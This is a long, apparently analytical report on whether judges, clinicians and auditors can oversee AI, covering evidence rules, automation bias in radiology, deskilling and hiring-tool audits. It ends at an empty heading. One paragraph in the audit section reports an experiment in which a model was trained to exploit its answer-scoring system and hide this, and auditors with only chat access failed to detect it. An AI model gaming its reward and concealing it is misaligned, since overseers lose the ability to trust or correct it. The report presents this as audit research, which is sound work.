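Checking a filing's citations doesn't reveal relevant cases that the AI left out. Judges usually rely on the opposing lawyer to point those out, but many people in civil disputes don't have a lawyer. Courts also have more to check, because AI makes long filings easy to produce. Wilbur reports that Susan Griffin, an appeals judge in British Columbia, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI-generated submissions.

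### How a US court admits expert evidence

Anyone can check a citation against the original decision, but there is often no similar way to check an AI system's opinion that two faces match or that a doctor missed a tumour. US courts have faced a similar problem with human experts for a century. From 1923, many followed the *Frye* test, which required an expert's method to be generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the method's reliability themselves. A judge may consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether experts in the field accept it.

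Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out the requirements. The party that offers an expert must show that it's more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Suppose a family sues over the triage tool that ignores beta-blockers, and the family's expert, a statistician, testifies that the tool underestimates how urgently patients who take them need care. The judge would ask how many patients' records the statistician examined, whether the analysis could separate the drug's effect from that of age, and whether the findings applied to the patient in this case. A judge could ask these questions without having used an AI system, but would need some grasp of statistics to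 weigh the answers.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Most supported the role that *Daubert* gives judges, and most could explain peer review and general acceptance. But only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and about as few understood error rates. Many of those judges will have retired since then, but law schools still don't require statistics courses.

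In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a description of an expert's study. Some read a sound version, and others read one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one. They read a written summary, with no opposing expert to point out the flaw, so the result shows how much judges may depend on that expert.

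Error rates matter even more for AI, because they let a court judge a system whose inner workings nobody can explain, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. If the police compare a suspect's photo with 500,000 others in a database, they should expect about 50 false matches. Even if the system also finds the culprit, a person picked at random from the 51 matches has only about a 2% chance of being the culprit. A witness could truthfully give the error rate as one in 10,000, and a judge who doesn't ask how many comparisons the police made could conclude that a match is almost certainly correct.

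Judges can sometimes expose unreliable evidence with a simple test. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a family trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but couldn't remember what he had asked it. Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot the same investment question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, all around $950,000. Though small, the differences showed that nobody could reproduce the expert's check without knowing his question. Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it.

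### What Rule 707 would change

Rule 702, which sets the standards for expert testimony, already applies when an expert relies on AI, but it leaves a gap when a party offers AI output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face-recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. The new rule would require AI output to meet Rule 702's standards whenever it would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a possible case in which a patient offers an AI report concluding that a physician missed a diagnosis.

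The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters thought too broad. Some wanted to require an expert every time AI evidence was offered, while others thought good validation tests could be enough. Under the compromise the committee reached in May 2026, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side advance notice.

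Under the guidance that accompanies the draft, judges would ask whether the training data represented the people in the case, whether anyone had tested the system in similar conditions, and whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it. They would also ask what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. The question about similar conditions could expose the triage tool's problem if someone thought to ask whether the tests had included patients on beta-blockers. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can describe how the developer trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs.

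The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the first version of the rule in May 2025, according to Proskauer. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to use AI instead of experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

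An expert requirement protects a defendant against an unexplained face match, but it could also keep out an AI analysis offered by a litigant who can't afford an expert and has no other way to challenge a company's figures.

The committee did not seek another round of public comment on the revised draft. According to Furman's report, it planned instead to talk with technology specialists at its autumn meeting, partly to decide whether courts need the rule at all. By that autumn, the rule's prospects were poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. Even if the committee revives the rule, it could not take effect until after May 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

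Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Under the hearsay rule, witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them as proof that it's true. But ChatGPT isn't a person, so no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that it named the defendant as the culprit. Judges already know the hearsay rule well, which is an advantage over asking them to master error rates. But courts would have to decide which of the rule's many exceptions make sense for a machine. Some exceptions rest on beliefs about human psychology, such as the idea that a person who has just had a shock has no time to make up a lie.

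Ontario's draft rules leave more to the judge's discretion. A court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data and its inputs, and to provide evidence that the system is reliable. Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the rules, told Wilbur that asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different result from asking about the worker's *lack* of productivity. The rules wouldn't automatically require parties to disclose their prompts, which may reveal legal strategy, but a judge could exclude the evidence if a party refused to disclose them.

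### Deepfakes

Deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings made with AI, raise the question of whether evidence is genuine. US courts require little proof that it is. Testimony from someone who knows the scene or the voice is usually enough. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at the committee's October 2026 meeting, a policy lawyer from OpenAI doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future, and a product manager from Meta said that people can't tell recent ones from real photographs. If they are right, fluency with AI won't help judges spot fakes, since people who use AI daily can't see the difference either.

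So far, few judges have had to rule on alleged deepfakes. In a Federal Judicial Center survey that Brinsa describes, 15 of 931 responding judges reported that a party had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. This count leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. One judge who responded described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to get someone indicted. Nobody has established whether AI was involved.

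The committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), and is holding it in reserve. To trigger an inquiry, a party who calls a video fake would need evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI had fabricated it, such as inconsistent timestamps or a missing original file. The party offering the video would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Having a draft ready would save time, but the rule would still have to go through public comment and several approvals.

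The first step guards against the "liar's dividend", where people dismiss genuine evidence by pointing out that deepfakes exist. Canadian judges have reached a similar position without a new rule. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario case in which the court accepted that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

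### How courts decide technical cases without expertise

Courts decided disputes about drugs, bridges and software long before AI, usually by letting each side call an expert and question the other's. This can work well, because an opposing expert has an incentive to look for the missing control group or the 500,000 comparisons, but it works badly when only one side can pay. If an expert charged $40,000, for example, a family suing for $2 million might find a lawyer willing to advance the money, but someone contesting the loss of a $10,000 benefit would not. Courts sometimes pay for experts for poor criminal defendants, but people in civil cases generally have no right to a court-funded expert.

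Paying for an expert isn't always enough, because the expert also needs access to the system. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to let the defence examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, although its maker had argued that the code was a trade secret. With a modern AI model, an expert would learn little from the code alone. The defence would need to test the version that produced the evidence, which the developer may since have replaced.

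Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint a neutral expert. The expert reports findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath. Judges rarely use this power. In a Federal Judicial Center study published in 1993, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only 20% of 431 federal judges had ever appointed such an expert, and about half of those had done so once. Many judges thought they should appoint experts only in exceptional cases because they wanted the parties to present their own evidence.

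Judges who did appoint experts almost always reached a result consistent with the expert's advice. The experts may have been right, but they may also have in effect decided the cases. In most civil cases the parties also have to pay the expert, so an appointment helps a poor litigant only if the judge makes the richer side pay. Neutral experts on AI are also hard to find, because many of the people who know the leading systems best have worked for the companies that make them.

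Appointing a panel of experts divides influence among several people, but it takes longer than appointing one. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to assess whether silicone breast implants caused disease throughout the body, a question at the centre of thousands of lawsuits. They reported two and a half years later that the evidence didn't support a link. The delay was tolerable because one report served so many cases, but a dispute over a single triage score couldn't justify such a long wait.

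Judges can also appoint a special master, as in Wilner's case, to handle part of a lawsuit, such as a complicated calculation or a dispute over documents. A master with a technical background could examine an AI company's confidential test records without showing them to its competitors. But the parties usually pay for the master, and if they object to the master's factual findings, the judge normally has to decide the disputed facts afresh. The judge then faces the technical question again, but with the master's report and specific objections to work from.

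Neutral scientific guidance can become controversial. The federal judiciary removed a disputed chapter on climate science from its guide to scientific evidence. Law360's *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter* reports that the National Academy of Sciences will review how the chapter came about. A chapter that helps one side in lawsuits against AI companies could meet the same objections.

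Some countries appoint judges with technical training. Germany's Federal Patent Court has judges with science or engineering degrees who sit alongside legally trained colleagues. This suits patent cases, because nearly all of them raise technical questions. But AI evidence can appear in a divorce, a burglary trial or a dispute over a job application, and no single court could hear all such cases.

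A dispute between Oracle and Google over the programming language Java shows how much a technically fluent judge can add. When Oracle's lawyers stressed the value of nine copied lines of code, the trial judge, William Alsup, a hobby programmer, replied that he had written similar code many times himself. The larger issue was whether copyright protected the way Java's commands were organised. Alsup ruled in 2012 that it didn't, but the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that specialises in patents, reversed him in 2014. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided for Google on the separate ground of fair use. Alsup's programming experience helped to settle the factual question about the nine lines in minutes, but the legal dispute continued until 2021.

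## Can clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes?

Medicine has the best experiments on run-time oversight, because researchers can count the AI errors that clinicians catch and the ones they let through. Doctors learn whether the AI was right more often than courts do, since an operation, a biopsy or a later diagnosis shows what was wrong with the patient, while a court that admits an AI face match may never learn whether the match was correct.

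### What AI added to breast screening

The largest of these trials, the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), found a clear benefit from AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of screening for breast cancer. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

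*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers each method found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers diagnosed over the next two years in women whose screening had found nothing.

| | With AI | Standard |
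|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Lund University also announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, but chance could easily explain the difference between 82 later cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more in these later cancers. It did so narrowly, as the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure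 this, or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis.

MASAI compared two complete workflows, so it doesn't measure how well radiologists supervise the software. It had no group in which the software worked alone, and its published totals don't show how often a radiologist found a cancer that the software had scored as low-risk.

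### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested directly whether radiologists catch an AI system's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

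| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so those cases alone would have given a hospital no reason to prefer its senior staff. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still misread more than half of the mammograms. The radiologists did not read the same images unaided, so harder mammograms may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but they could hardly explain a fall of 60 percentage points.

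Clinicians did much better in a crossover experiment in China. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked scans of 200 knees for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Half started with AI and half without, and they switched after a two-week break. The AI was a real system that made its own mistakes and displayed its confidence in each answer. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of its errors and warned them not to rely on it completely.

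Accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. Splitting the published results by whether the AI was right shows where the gain came from:

| | Share of readings | Clinicians correct without AI | Clinicians correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| AI wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 87.2% | 96.4% |

The AI alone would have scored 90.9%, so clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this "synergy" and set it as their highest standard for oversight. The gain was largest for orthopaedic doctors with no training in sports medicine, whose accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5%. Sports medicine experts, who were already more accurate than the AI, improved from 96.5% to 98.2%.

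But the AI also made clinicians worse on the cases it got wrong. In 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. These made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians still made with the AI's help. Some of these switches may be ordinary inconsistency, since in about 60 readings a clinician switched from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so hospitals can't measure automation bias by asking staff about it.

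The researchers calculated that withholding the AI's least reliable answers would have cut the number of misleading cases by about 42%, but they did not test this with clinicians. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), Brown, Wrenn and colleagues study the same remedy for predictions that may be less accurate for some groups of patients. Warnings are a milder option. They improved physicians' scores in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with deliberately wrong chatbot advice. Both remedies require a way to identify doubtful outputs. If a triage tool doesn't account for beta-blockers, its confidence score would be no lower for a patient who takes them, so a warning based on that score wouldn't help.

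### What simulated errors can show

Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Researchers choose high error rates because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to see enough errors. The results show how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion, but not how many patients will be harmed in practice. If *r* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, then

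overall accuracy = (1 − *r*) × accuracy when the AI is right + *r* × accuracy when it is wrong

If 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be about 62%. With 3% wrong, it would be about 78%, close to their accuracy with correct suggestions.

The second figure holds only if people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, which is doubtful. Radiologists have a reason to stay alert when they see a wrong suggestion every few minutes, but may stop checking if they see one only once a month. Simulations could therefore make clinicians look more vigilant than they are at work. They could also make clinicians look less careful than they are, because mistakes harm no one and participants often can't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

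The kind of error matters too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast images with an estimated risk of cancer. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The advanced trainees resisted bad advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, probably because the task was easier. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the findings were already written out. The two groups were only a few years apart in training, and the advanced group had completed a placement in breast imaging, which suggests that specific practice can matter more than age.

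A team at the University of Nottingham tested readers on real errors made by a commercial AI system. Ten professional mammogram readers reviewed 60 cases without AI, then reviewed them again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, however, readers were correct more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

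Cameras showed that the readers' eyes paused slightly less often on cancers that the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This change was small compared with the drop in detection, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Telling readers to look carefully at every image might not be enough to prevent this.

Using real AI errors makes the Nottingham experiment more realistic, but the researchers chose an unusual set of cases. Forty of the 60 women had cancer, compared with about eight in 1,000 in MASAI, and the AI had missed 14 of the 40. Both mammography experiments are good evidence that automation bias affects specialists. Neither contradicts MASAI, because a system can mislead radiologists when it's wrong and still help overall if it's right often enough.

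### Does working with AI erode skill?

A clinician who relies on AI for years may also become worse at noticing its mistakes. Colonoscopy is well suited to studying this deskilling because it already has a standard measure of doctors' skill, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the live video.

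In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that this detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% at four Polish centres after they introduced AI, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if AI caused the drop, long experience did not prevent it.

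The study can't establish that AI was the cause, because it compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups of doctors. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes that it's unclear how the centres selected all the patients who had examinations without AI in the second period. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The share of women fell from 62% to 55% between the periods, but that should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas.

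In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Workload is a plausible alternative explanation, since hurried doctors may find less. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so doctors may mainly have lost skill, if any, at finding smaller growths.

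Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. It matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived maintained their higher detection rates. The study covers a much longer period than the Polish one, but one centre's staff and habits may not be typical.

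*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 13 doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of any type, not just an adenoma, at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The less experienced group's increase from the first phase to the last, which could suggest learning, disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors who had found fewer polyps from the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the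 group's figure.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The study also didn't count the smallest polyps, where a loss of vigilance might show first. And AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one, so he has contributed evidence on each side.

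Budzyń, Mori and a co-author have since described their Polish study as hypothesis-generating. They also pointed out that deskilling could make AI look better than it is. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If using AI at other times had already lowered the detection rate of every doctor in the comparison groups by six percentage points, only two points of the eight-point difference would be a real improvement. That is the worst case, since many of those doctors may have had little exposure to AI.

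Some loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if AI improved results overall. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. These records would have made the Polish study's question much easier to answer, and they cost little where hospitals already track detection rates.

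### What does a reviewer add to a better model?

In the knee experiment, the clinicians could improve on the AI because it was only slightly more accurate than they were. Chatbots soon outperformed clinicians by a wider margin on written cases. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

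The physicians therefore had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, but gained almost nothing from it. One reason may be that they had not been trained to prompt it, while the researchers had carefully refined their own prompts. The scoring also gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a chatbot does quickly and thoroughly. The 92% is a rough estimate because it comes from only six cases.

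Later trials with newer models or better-designed ways of working found larger gains. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and explained where they differed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% to 85%, those using conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant built on GPT-4o with 13 Spanish family doctors, who spoke with 260 simulated patients. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which makes it seem more helpful than it would in ordinary practice, and one author works for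 the company that makes it.

All these models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, so the gap between model and doctor on such cases has probably grown. Whether a reviewer still helps depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many correct answers the reviewer spoils. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if

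(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*

In the knee experiment, clinicians gave the right answer in 67% of the cases where the AI was wrong and a wrong answer in about 0.7% of those where it was right. If they kept those habits while the AI improved, the results would be:

| AI alone | AI with the same clinicians | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90.9% | 96.4% | +5.5 |
| 95% | 97.7% | +2.7 |
| 99% | 99.0% | about 0 |
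| 99.9% | 99.3% | −0.6 |

Clinicians who were excellent reviewers of a 91% accurate system would make a 99.9% accurate one worse, even if they were just as skilled. In practice, they would probably overrule the better system less often, which would help, but its errors would be rarer and might be harder to spot. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital may reasonably accept several unnecessary scans to avoid one missed cancer, in which case review is worth keeping for longer as systems improve.

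Review also adds less when the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. In the Spanish trial, the assistant produced suggestions even for doctors who couldn't see them. When its leading diagnosis was wrong, 38.8% of these doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 55.8% of those who could see it. The difference might be overreliance, but it was not statistically significant. Counting every shared error as automation bias would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem. A second doctor wouldn't have helped much with those cases either, unless that doctor had different training or more information.

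Another option is to have the AI check the clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health clinics in Kenya. A tool built on an OpenAI model read clinicians' notes during the visit and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. They examined the patient and formed a view before seeing any advice, which preserved some independence. But they still had to judge whether each warning was right, so the arrangement still needs competent clinicians.

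### Review that loosens in stages

If review becomes less useful as a system improves, permanently reviewing every output may waste doctors' time. Utah is testing an alternative in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

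The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. Suppose the system made a harmful choice for one patient in 200, the same rate at which the invented triage tool under-rates patients. The chance that no such error occurs among the first 100 patients is

0.995^100 ≈ 61%

so even a perfect reviewer would probably see nothing wrong before the first stage ended. Among the first 500 patients, the chance falls to about 8%. Reviewers who catch only two-thirds of errors, as the clinicians in the knee experiment did, would have about a 19% chance of finding none in 500. The weekly sample could find such an error later, but if it covered 20 patients, a case would turn up only about once in ten weeks.

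Acne is a sensible place to accept that risk because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it. A triage error can kill someone the same night, so checking a weekly sample would come too late for that patient, although it could still reveal a pattern. The number of patients is also a poor guide to when to loosen review if the company updates the system along the way. An update after the 500th patient could introduce errors that the physicians who checked the first 500 could not have seen, which is a good reason to restart the count after any major change.

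Some medical AI already works without a clinician checking each result. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with such damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. The makers had to show that the system was accurate enough before clinics could use it without a specialist's review. Utah's pilot gathers much of its evidence while treating patients, so its safety depends more on how carefully physicians review the first few hundred prescriptions.

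## Can auditors and regulators inspect AI systems?

Auditors and regulators can find patterns that a clinician would miss, but they see only the evidence that a company publishes, agrees to share or must hand over by law.

### What an AI audit involves

The word "audit" covers work of very different depth, from reading a policy to searching a model's training data.

| Level | What the auditor does | Skill needed | Access needed |
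|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Checks that policies, test reports and notices exist and agree with each other | Careful reading, knowledge of the rules and the field | Paperwork, sometimes only a public website |
| Outputs | Runs chosen cases through the system, or compares its past outputs with what happened later | Statistics, knowledge of the field | The working system, or its logs and outcome records |
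| Model | Studies the model's internal calculations, or retrains a copy to bring out hidden abilities | Machine-learning research | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training |
| Training | Searches training data and records for the source of a behaviour | Machine-learning research, data engineering | The developer's data, code and staff |

A deeper audit isn't always better. The invented triage tool's specification would list five inputs, and an auditor who knew some pharmacology could see that medication wasn't one of them. Running test cases wouldn't reveal this problem, because the tool gives the same score to any two patients with the same five inputs. Studying its internal calculations wouldn't reveal it either, because they would show that a fast pulse raises the urgency, as its makers intended.

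Deeper audits matter more when failures are rare or when a system may not behave as its documents describe. If an auditor runs *n* randomly chosen cases and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, because

(1 − 3/*n*)^*n* ≈ 0.05

After 3,000 clean tests, a chatbot might still fail once in 1,000 conversations. At ten million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. This estimate assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that the system behaves the same way in both.

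An experiment at Anthropic shows how much an auditor's access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would. Four teams are too few to prove much, but outside auditors usually have the same limited access as the fourth team.

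### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has required audits of hiring software for longer than almost anywhere else. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the employer has notified applicants. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023, according to the department's guidance.

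The audit itself is simple. For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a hiring tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 21% / 30% = 0.70. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish this ratio and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits the law requires measure only differences in outcomes by race and gender. They don't have to cover age, disability, or whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

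Anyone who can use a spreadsheet can check such a ratio, and anyone with a web browser can check whether an employer has published one. Yet the agency reviewed 32 companies and found only one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that auditors working for the New York State Comptroller examined the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Several of the 17 may involve the same company, and nobody had established that any of them was a violation. Even so, a few borderline cases can't explain a gap this wide.

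The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right agency. The agency relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, but it received only two about hiring tools in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists incomplete records and inadequate reviews of the bias audits that employers published. The agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

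Avoiding these failures would not have required much knowledge of AI. Another was harder to fix because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that has no such tool or one that is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* reports that students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants, but it could not determine how many of the others had broken the law. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), likewise says that the agency had the most trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. To tell the three cases apart, the agency would have to ask employers what software they use and insist on an answer.

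The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August that another audit by the Comptroller had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. But the list may be longer because agencies are reporting better, using more AI or both, and only an independent check could show what is missing from it.

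### Internal and financial auditors

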